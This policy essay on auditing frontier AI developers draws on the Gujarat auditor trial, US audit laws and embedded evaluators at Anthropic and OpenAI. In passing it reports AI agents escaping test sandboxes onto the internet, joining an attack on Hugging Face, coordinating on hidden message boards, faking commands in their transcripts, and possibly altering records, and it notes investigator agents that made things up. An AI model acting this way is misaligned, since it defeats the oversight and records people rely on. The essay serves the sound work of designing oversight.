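The department's largest recent settlement, $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay, also contains a well-designed condition. DoorDash must set up a monitoring system that includes a platform where workers can send details of their trips straight to the department, so some of the evidence about whether DoorDash pays properly will come from people with a reason to report underpayment. A similar channel for Local Law 144 would be harder to build because rejected applicants see so little of the hiring process, but vendors could report which employers use their tools.

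Other changes affect what employers stand to lose. In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to state that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever the employer intended. That makes a biased tool riskier to use and a bad audit riskier to publish. Connecticut has passed a law on the same kind of software that takes effect in October 2027 and requires notice to applicants instead of audits. The National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the law also lets evidence of anti-bias testing count in discrimination cases. This gives employers a reason to test, which New York's audit law did not.

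### Three ways to word a duty about safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks share the weakness in New York's definition. In a typical framework, the developer promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, and the developer judges when that has happened. If no extra safeguards appear, an outsider may not know whether the model did not reach that level, the tests were poor, or nobody ran them. Large developers publish test results for major models, so outsiders know more than a job applicant in New York. But much of the danger in the summer of 2026 came from models still in research and testing.

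A duty to *publish* a framework is easy to enforce and would have changed nothing that summer, since OpenAI had already published one.

SB 53 also requires developers to *follow* the framework. This duty concerns conduct, but the regulator has to prove a breach. Suppose the framework promises that staff will "escalate serious events". The OpenAI staff who let the hacking test continue in June might argue that they had done so. If a developer keeps no records, the regulator can hardly prove otherwise.

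A duty to *demonstrate on request* that a safeguard worked puts the burden of proof on the developer. The regulator might pick a test from the previous week and ask for proof that the test environment had no route to the internet. If a regulator had asked in May, OpenAI would probably have discovered its agents' route to the internet two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic would have had no proof to offer. A developer with no log fails the first request, and the regulator does not need to know whether an incident happened.

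A demonstration can still mislead if the developer prepares a special system for it. The regulator should therefore choose the test afterwards and ask for records that the developer must already have.

### A weak condition rewritten

Here is a condition of a familiar kind:

> The developer shall maintain appropriate processes to monitor its models during internal testing and to respond to incidents.

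A company could satisfy this with a four-page policy. A stronger version, with invented numbers, might read as follows:

> 1. This condition covers every run in which a model can execute commands or contact other systems, on the developer's computers or a contractor's, including research and tests. The developer keeps a complete list of these runs. The regulator may compare the list with the cloud provider's billing records.
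> 2. The developer saves every action the model takes, with the model version and settings, for two years. Neither the model nor the team running the test can alter these records.
> 3. Before a test that is meant to be offline, the developer tries to reach the internet from inside the test environment and saves the result. If the attempt succeeds, the test does not start.
> 4. A named person on duty can halt any run without asking a manager, and must do so within one hour of learning that a model has reached a system outside the approved environment. Only someone outside the testing team may approve a restart, in writing.
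> 5. Four times a year the regulator picks 20 runs from the past 90 days. The developer hands over the records of each within five working days. A missing record counts as a failure.
> 6. Once a year a regulator-approved tester stages 50 incidents, without warning, during ordinary work. The developer passes if its staff detect at least 40 and halt each of those within one hour of detecting it.
> 7. Finding and reporting a real incident is not a breach of this condition. If a fault outside the developer's control destroys records, the developer reports this within three days and stops the affected runs until recording resumes.
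> 8. The developer may replace the method in clause 2 or 3 if the regulator agrees, after a trial, that the new method works at least as well.

Clause 1 removes the discretion that undermined New York's law. Without the billing records, a developer could leave an awkward run off its list. Those records wouldn't cover a run on the developer's own chips, which would need some other check. Clause 7 keeps the condition from penalizing a company for looking for problems.

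The pass mark in clause 6 requires the same proportion as the staged programme in the previous section, which asked a team to find 8 of 10 incidents, but the clause 6 test is much more reliable. If the chance of catching each incident is independent of the others, a team that catches 90% of incidents on average would fail the 10-incident test about 7% of the time, and a team that catches only 70% would pass it 38% of the time. With 50 incidents and a pass mark of 40, the stronger team fails about 1% of the time and the weaker one passes about 8% of the time. More incidents would separate the teams further but take more staff time. The test also covers only the kinds of incident that the tester can imagine.

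### Who has to be there to check

A strong condition means more work for the regulator as well as the developer. If reading one run's records takes half a day, clause 5 takes the regulator 40 working days a year for each developer. Six developers would require slightly more than one full-time post. Whoever fills it must understand the records well enough to notice what is missing, and people with that skill can earn far more at the companies they would be checking.

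*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) applies this point to the most common proposals for regulating AI. Disclosure helps only if an agency has the expertise to decide what information matters and to verify it. Registration brings problems of volume and evasion. Licensing needs officials who can supervise the licence holders, and it may protect large companies from new competitors. Audits can be effective, but they are expensive and the auditors must stay independent. Guha and colleagues argue that before choosing among these tools, lawmakers should ask whether anyone can comply and whether compliance would reduce the harm. Otherwise they risk "regulation as window dressing". The article borrows the idea of writing rules with compliance built in from Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency.

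Local Law 144 is an almost exact example of this, because the city gave a new subject to an agency with no experts in it and no money to hire any. Legislatures rarely fund an agency before it has a law to enforce, so waiting for capacity could mean waiting forever. New York did eventually hire data scientists, about five years after passing the law. But frontier developers release new models every few months, so a regulator of frontier AI would do better to get its staff and its duties in the same budget.

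### Whether legal duties produce only the minimum

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, is wary of legal requirements for another reason. In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, he told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win the support inside a company that deeper changes need. Engineers also have little reason to show an inspector the worst parts of a system, even if they might show them to a trusted adviser.

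Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's two new laws on auditors, thinks voluntary testing is the greater danger, because a company may test its models to reassure the public without really trying to find problems. She believes strong legal requirements can prevent this.

New York's experience partly supports both of them. Employers there did the minimum or less, as O'Shaughnessy would expect. But the law required only a summary on a website, and employers could define their tools as falling outside it. Bauer-Kahan's answer depends on the word "strong". A company that does the bare minimum under the rewritten condition still has a log, a person who can halt tests and a team that catches most staged incidents. She has less of an answer on candour, because no clause can make an engineer volunteer a worry that the regulator hasn't thought of.

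An external body can make the testable precautions compulsory and keep wider reviews voluntary, while promising not to fine developers for faults they find in a voluntary review, report promptly and fix. The promise has to exclude faults the developer already knew about, or companies will delay reporting them until the next voluntary review.

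## Who audits and who pays the auditor

A lenient auditor can undo a well-written condition, and auditors have a reason to be lenient when the developer chose them and might hire them again. It is usually hard to tell how often this happens, because nobody knows what a stricter auditor would have reported. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided this problem by measuring the same thing twice, and it remains the best experimental evidence on auditors' independence.

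### The Gujarat trial

Under a scheme that Gujarat's High Court introduced in 1996, heavily polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution from its drains and boiler chimneys, and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a certificate, which the regulator renewed every two years and could revoke if it caught them filing a false report. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

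In practice, a factory could shop around for the report it wanted. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the area, would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently making up at least some of their figures. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely used them.

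The researchers worked with the regulator and took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to the audit rule. They chose 233 at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
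- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 factories kept the old system, and towards the end of the second year the colleges repeated some of the readings there too. For particulates (soot and dust) from boilers, the auditors had reported 7% of these factories over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit.

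Under the new rules, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%, but 39% of the particulate readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

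Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers sent teams to measure pollution in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures the usual spread between readings). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the result, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because mainly the worst polluters cleaned up.

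### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Some evidence on their separate effects comes from outside the randomised design. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported rose abruptly at the factories under the new rules but not at the others. At factories under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately when the colleges had recently checked their work, which is tentative evidence that the repeat checks helped.

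Duflo and colleagues argue that higher fees, repeat checks and random assignment each depended on the others. An auditor could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked the work. With repeat checks alone, auditors would have a reason to be known as lenient, because factories would still hire them. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

An AI auditor can have a financial incentive to soften its report. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years, for a total of $10 million. A harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, which costs the auditor $4 million on average. A soft report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $30 million in lost business, or $1.5 million on average. The auditor is therefore $2.5 million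 better off on average if it softens the report.

| Change | Expected cost of a harsh report | Expected cost of a soft report | Better for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | $1.5 million | Soft |
| Repeat checks raise the chance of exposure to 20% | $4 million | $6 million | Harsh |
| The same checks, but exposure costs only $10 million | $4 million | $2 million | Soft |
| The developer cannot influence who gets the contract | None | $1.5 million | Harsh |

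In this example, repeat checks work only if somebody punishes bad auditors. Preventing the developer from choosing its auditor works without punishment, though the developer could still offer a bribe.

The Gujarat factories had reason to fear an honest report, because in the year before the trial the regulator had ordered the water or electricity cut off at about one in ten of them. A factory at more than ten times the pollution limit faced a closure warning or disconnection over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for one slightly over the limit. This is probably why the dirtiest factories were the ones that cleaned up. An honest audit of an AI developer would have less effect if no official was prepared to act on it.

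More frequent inspections did not have the same effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) also describes a second experiment, in which retired officials roughly doubled government inspections at randomly chosen factories, from two a year to four. The regulator cited these factories for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The paper attributes this to the several steps that remained between an inspection and a penalty. The estimate was preliminary and imprecise, so it does not show that inspections are useless.

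Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors a rule in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and set their fees in advance, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Duflo co-founded J-PAL, and 3ie helped fund the trial, so neither is a neutral source on the trial's influence. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

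### Bond ratings as a closer comparison

Much of an AI audit will be opinion, for example about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate for a model's abilities. In this respect an audit is more like a bond rating, which is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, than like a pollution reading, which is a number that a second person can check.

Since the 1970s, companies selling bonds have usually paid for the credit ratings. Before 2008, a bank selling securities built from mortgages could show them to several agencies, learn roughly what rating each would give, and hire the most generous. The agencies gave many of these securities their top rating, then downgraded them drastically soon afterwards. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that the business model was partly to blame. One found that, at a single agency, the monitoring staff judged such securities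 more accurately than the staff who dealt with clients. The other compared an agency that charged the sellers of bonds with one that charged investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Governments left the basic arrangement in place, and sellers still choose which credit agencies rate their securities. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to charge for their work upfront, so that sellers could no longer shop around for free. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a reform similar to Gujarat's, in which a board would assign agencies to new securities of this kind, but the final law only ordered a study.

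The risk to an auditor's reputation does not always outweigh a client's fees. Defenders of private auditing say that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the false accounts of the energy company Enron. The collapse certainly frightened other accountants, but Andersen had the same reputation to lose when it approved the accounts, and Enron had paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of that for services other than the audit.

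Two features of frontier AI could make the problem worse. There are very few large developers, and an auditor with six possible clients loses a sixth of its market when it offends one. Auditors' mistakes are also harder to expose than those of credit rating agencies, because a bad rating comes to light when the borrower defaults, while an unsafe developer may go years without an accident. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds that experts agree on little about which AI risks matter most, so an auditor accused of leniency can often defend its judgment as a difference of professional opinion.

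An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to examine unreleased models and internal records. METR has reviewed incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic and says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but a developer can decline to invite it back. This doesn't show that METR softens its reports, and a non-profit that depends on donors' trust has good reason not to. But paying auditors from another source would solve only part of the problem, because developers would still control access.

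### Who hires the auditor under American schemes

Three American laws set rules for audits of frontier developers, and two bills would do the same. All five leave the choice of auditor largely to the developer.

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the only current or forthcoming law that requires audits. From 1 January 2028, developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have suitable expertise and be free of specified conflicts of interest, according to the law firm Cooley. The developer decides what to redact before sending the report to the state, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that officials have no explicit right to see the full version. Officials may therefore have little evidence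 for judging whether an auditor has been lenient.

Cooley also warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and supply evidence for lawsuits. A company that takes this warning seriously has another reason to prefer an auditor who writes cautiously.

California regulates auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, which Mondaq describes as two tiers. From 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting audits of compliance with the state's AI laws without registering. An auditor may not check its own earlier work, or assign anyone who had major responsibility for the subject of the audit at the developer in the previous 12 months. SB 813 lets auditors apply for a higher credential as independent verification organisations, which must report each year on any funding that bears on their independence.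 Commissioning an audit under SB 813 gives a developer some help in court, because the audit is relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from its model.

A later order by the governor brought some of the deadlines forward. The state must now publish its rules for the higher credential by 1 May 2027, and the registry should open in the same year. (Mondaq gives both May and December as the deadline for the registry.)

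The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would create two levels of audit. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million in that time, would have to hire an auditor every year. A developer that has spent $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, would also have to retain a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would assess the developer continuously and report at least every six months, simultaneously to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

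The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would also require yearly verification. Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier that has no financial stake in them. They would then have to choose one that the state has accredited. State officials could inspect the full report and bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs at frontier developers for a period after they leave the verifier.

| Scheme | Must developers be audited? | Who chooses and pays | Can the developer drop the auditor? | State's check on the auditor | Status in December 2026 |
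|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The developer | Yes, by hiring another the next year | Rules on expertise and conflicts of interest | Law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer | Yes | Registration; optional credential; removal from the registry | Law, with registration compulsory from 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | The developer, from licensed verifiers if it is very large | Yes, unless later regulations limit this | Licence that the government can revoke; extra assessments on demand | Not passed |
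| New York S. 10373 | Yes, yearly | The developer, from accredited verifiers after 2028 | Yes | Accreditation that the state can revoke | Not enacted by late October |
| Gujarat since its reform | Yes, yearly | The regulator assigns at random and sets the fee | No | Certificate that the regulator can revoke | In force since 2015 |

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and New York's current legislative session ends with the year. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI had endorsed the federal bill's audit requirement, the first time the company had supported one at federal level. The bill would let OpenAI choose its own verifier, which makes it easier for the company to support than random assignment would be. But it would also give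 federal officials far more information about OpenAI than they now have.

Both bills forbid a developer to make the auditor's payment depend on the findings. But a developer can still reward a lenient auditor with the next contract, which was the problem in Gujarat.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to Gujarat's repeat checks. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately controlled, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had ignored it. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing. But the bill doesn't require a different verifier to carry out the repeat assessment, and firms seldom find errors when they check their own work.

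The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Its supporters can reasonably say that few firms would otherwise accept the work, since damages from one disaster could bankrupt a small auditor. But with these lawsuits mostly barred, the main penalty a verifier faces is losing its licence. If there are only three licensed verifiers, the Under Secretary will hesitate to revoke any of their licences, much as the IMF hesitates to cut off a large borrower.

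### The case for letting developers choose

Developers release new models every few months, and a developer can hire an auditor faster than a government agency can. The developer also knows which specialists are competent. New York City's consumer department, which had no AI experts, would have struggled to choose a good auditor of hiring software, and a state emergency agency might struggle just as much to choose one for frontier models.

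Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works, and a new one every year would spend months finding out where the records are. Every change of auditor gives another set of outsiders sensitive knowledge about the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where auditors must learn a client's affairs in depth, as in finance, a regulator could assign them for longer than a year.

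The same researchers also found some evidence that Gujarat auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even under the old system. A developer that wants to convince customers or insurers might hire the strictest auditor available, because a lenient one would not convince them. But the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to do this.

A government that assigns auditors could also use that power against a company it disliked. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and a court found one of the Pentagon's two designations to be unlawful retaliation. Drawing auditors at random from a published list would make it harder to target a company this way, though officials would still decide who was on the list.

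Cost is a weak reason to let a developer choose its auditor. A $10 million audit would take less than 0.02% of the yearly revenue of a developer that earns $60 billion, so taxpayers need not pay for it. But a levy on developers could also fund the audit, without letting the developer choose the auditor. Expertise and continuity are reasons to keep a competent auditor for a long time. None of these three arguments explains why the developer should be able to dismiss the auditor after a bad report.

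### Pooled funding and smaller steps

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments appoint auditors from a pool according to their expertise, and use public money and industry fees to pay for outside auditors and public AI institutes. The proposal is based on nine American regimes for checking high-risk industries, including aviation, nuclear power and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were uncertain, the possible harm to outsiders was great and the information was sensitive. The study therefore suggests that public bodies take part directly in tests that need access to a model's internal workings, while private firms audit governance and security under public supervision. It describes the arrangements in these industries but did not measure how well they work.

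An audit pool for AI might charge each developer in proportion to its spending on computing power. The regulator would hold the money, keep a list of qualified auditors, remove any with a conflict of interest and draw one at random for a three-year term. Developers would lobby over the size of the levy, and legislators could leave the pool short of money by freezing the rate. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees accounting firms in the United States, already collects a similar levy from listed companies, based largely on their market value. But that money pays for the overseer, and the companies still hire their own auditors.

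Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. If only five firms could audit a frontier developer, and three were excluded because they had recently worked for it, the draw would be between two firms and the developer could guess which one it would get.

A legislature unwilling to create a pool could still remove much of the auditor's incentive to be lenient. It could let the developer choose from three auditors proposed by the regulator, fix the auditor's term at three years and require the regulator's consent to any dismissal. A weaker option would copy the rule for American listed companies, which must announce a change of accountant and disclose certain recent disagreements with the former one. An AI developer that replaced its auditor after a harsh report would then at least have to explain the change publicly.

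A state could also adopt the Gujarat reform's repeat checks without a pool. The checks should cover facts on which two honest auditors would agree, because a difference of opinion is weak evidence that either did poor work. A second auditor could re-read a sample of the test records, or repeat the comparison of the list of runs with the cloud provider's bills. The regulator could then drop auditors whose findings repeatedly differed from the second auditor's. In Gujarat the colleges repeated one visit in five, which was enough as part of the whole package but might not be enough alone.

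### Whether there are enough auditors

There seems to be no reliable public count of frontier AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers hold licences, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

The best-known evaluators are small. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding program, and had a few dozen staff in 2025. It can refuse developers' money because donors fund it. Irregular, which helped run the tests in which Anthropic's models escaped onto the internet, sells its services to developers and raised $80 million from investors in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, but it works for the British government and is not available for hire. The figures for METR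 and Irregular are at least a year old, and both organizations have probably grown.

The laws may not require many people. If the Illinois act covers ten developers and each yearly audit takes eight people three months, the audits would need the equivalent of 20 full-time staff. If the FRONTIER Act also passes and five very large developers each need a verifier with 15 people working all year, that adds 75. The total of 95 is tiny compared with the accounting profession, but it is more than METR's staff in 2025, and auditing firms, like regulators, would have to compete with developers for most of these people. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of auditing staff of their own.

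Large accounting firms could supply some of the missing people. They know how to check whether a company follows its own rules, and California's law treats licensed accountants as meeting some of its requirements. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract specialised work, so an accounting firm could examine the records while a smaller company tested the models. But the large firms also have conflicts of interest. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's business product in 2024, and Deloitte agreed in 2025 to make Claude available to about 470,000 employees. A firm that makes money from a developer's products may be a poor judge of whether to restrict them.

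Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. The people best able to audit a frontier developer have often worked for one recently, and a ban on later employment, which New York's bill would allow, could deter young researchers who may want to work for a developer later. California's 12-month limit is a sensible compromise because it applies only to people who had major responsibility for the matter under audit.

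A shortage of auditors can also make them more independent. An auditor with a waiting list can replace a client it loses, whereas auditors in Gujarat competed for work until the price of an audit fell below the cost of doing one. The shortage helps only if clients are not also scarce and the law requires every large developer to buy an audit.

Illinois developers will need auditors in January 2028 whether or not good ones exist, so some may get weak audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would instead have to retain a verifier starting a year after the government first licensed one with capacity to take a client. This avoids demanding audits that nobody can perform. But if no qualified firm applied, the duty would never begin, and the largest developers would have little reason to help the profession grow.

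## What auditors can see and publish

Even an auditor with no reason to be lenient can report only on what the developer lets it see, and a badly run developer has to give it more access than a well-run one. Accountants have worked this way for decades. If a company has sound internal controls, such as a second person who approves each payment, its auditor tests the controls and checks a modest sample of payments, but if the controls are weak, the auditor has to check many more payments directly.

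Accountants calculate the risk that an audit misses a serious error by multiplying the chance that an error occurs, the chance that the company's controls miss it, and the chance that the auditor's own checks miss it. Suppose the auditor of an AI developer accepts a 5% risk overall and assumes that an error has occurred. If the developer's monitoring misses one error in five, the auditor's checks can miss up to one in four, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the developer has no monitoring, the auditor's checks can miss only one in twenty. To stay within these limits for an error that affects 2% of test runs, the auditor needs a random sample of 69 runs at the monitored developer and 149 at the unmonitored one.

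This assumes that every run left a record. Where a developer kept none, the auditor has to reconstruct events from cloud bills, leftover files and the memories of staff. Some reconstruction is necessary even when a company has plenty of records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside study of the Hugging Face break-in, relied on transcripts that did not show when an agent took each action. The investigators estimated the times and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI recovered. Most transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, partly because of system resets, and in about 7% of the transcripts agents had faked commands that they appeared to run. An auditor therefore can't trust a frontier developer's records without checking them, even when the company is honest, because its models may have altered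 them.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor sees and how much it accepts without checking. Their cost estimates are rough, and their dates are projections made in January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | When feasible | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Several versions of one system, tested from outside for a few weeks or months, and a few internal documents | Nearly everything the company states about itself | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
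| 2. Moderate | Part of the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews across departments, over months | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Every model in full, any process or decision, all relevant staff, and internal messages about safety, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027, if large investments begin soon | Several million dollars a year |
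| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips themselves, surprise inspections, and several independent teams, continuously | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or to break well-tested encryption | Perhaps late 2027, on the same condition | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They warn that an audit can describe the system it examined correctly and still be wrong about the company. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, about 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A level 1 audit of ChatGPT that summer could have been accurate in every detail without covering that model.

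The audit levels don't suit weak organisations well. Much of a level 2 audit consists of comparing records of decisions with the company's stated policies, so a developer that keeps no such records will quickly, and justifiably, get a bad report. But the auditor still won't know what the models did. To find out, the auditor needs the authority to look anywhere and question anyone, which comes only at level 3. Level 3 also depends on detailed logs, so a developer without them has to start keeping them before anyone can audit it thoroughly.

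### Anthropic's evaluators and OpenAI's

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the leading AI companies host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the developer. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would host them too, with "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

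CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describe Anthropic's terms. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's terms at length on his blog, thezvi.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff, with company computers and office space | Staff of four organisations, including six people from Apollo |
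| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Apollo: whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice. METR: misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Transluce: the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire: the inner workings of models during training |
| Systems | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, code, training data, test results and monitoring records, depending on the task |
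| Staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Apollo may talk to pre-approved employees and ask for others |
| Internal messages | No explicit mention of Slack in press accounts | No access to Slack |
| Duration | No end date in press accounts | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce, with about eight more planned for 2027 |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings | Apollo will publish two reports. Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
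| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may publicly dispute them | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain the effect |

Anthropic's terms are clearly broader, but only METR has them. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. A developer might therefore satisfy a law or contract that required only "an embedded evaluator" by appointing one with very few rights.

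Excluding model architecture could also matter, because some designs would let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read. An evaluator who is not allowed to see the design would find it harder to warn of this in advance. CNA reports that the same conflict recurs in negotiations with AI companies, because the information an evaluator needs to judge a risk can be something the company regards as a trade secret.

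Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly right, because METR works at Anthropic by invitation and cannot order changes, whereas a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave and their agencies can order it to change. However, METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners' reports are confidential.

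OpenAI's programme drew more criticism. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that the assessors had very narrow tasks, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that nobody could read Slack. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is a serious gap for an outside body because SB 53 penalises developers for failing to follow their published frameworks. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller.

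OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR, the American public radio network, that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to meet employees who are not on the approved list and can use a procedure to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. OpenAI also presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which promised much less than Altman did.

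Companies have reason to be cautious. Evaluators who work with several developers could carry secrets from one to another, and METR now works inside two direct rivals. METR's *Updates* also disclose two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and in the other they probed its public-facing systems, although METR believes they got no sensitive information. But these risks are a better reason for locked computers and strict contracts than for withholding Slack messages, because an assessor who can be trusted with unreleased models and training data can probably be trusted with messages about them.

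The restriction most likely to matter at a weak organisation is on publishing what employees say. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or grudge. But if an engineer tells Apollo that nobody reads the monitoring alerts at weekends, and no document shows this either way, Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI confirms it. Otherwise Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but not what it was.

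### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best evidence of what outsiders can learn in a short visit. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research planned to work at OpenAI's offices for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in all. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth.

OpenAI set the study period and agreed with the auditors on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had proposed. The agreement excluded the agents' use of hidden message boards during training since May, the spread of the intrusion through OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. The auditors could therefore explain in detail what the agents did but could not judge the company's response.

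The return visits improved the report considerably. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the attack. After METR pointed out how incomplete they were, OpenAI supplied 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together held about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators used these and a copy of the board to establish that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR estimates that it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the relevant week.

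Three people could not read that much in six days, so the investigators had AI agents read it and based their report largely on the agents' findings. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attackers. The investigators' agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but they often missed the most important points and sometimes made things up. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a deceptive act so mildly that its account was substantially misleading. METR noticed no deliberate deception by these agents but writes that it cannot rule it out.

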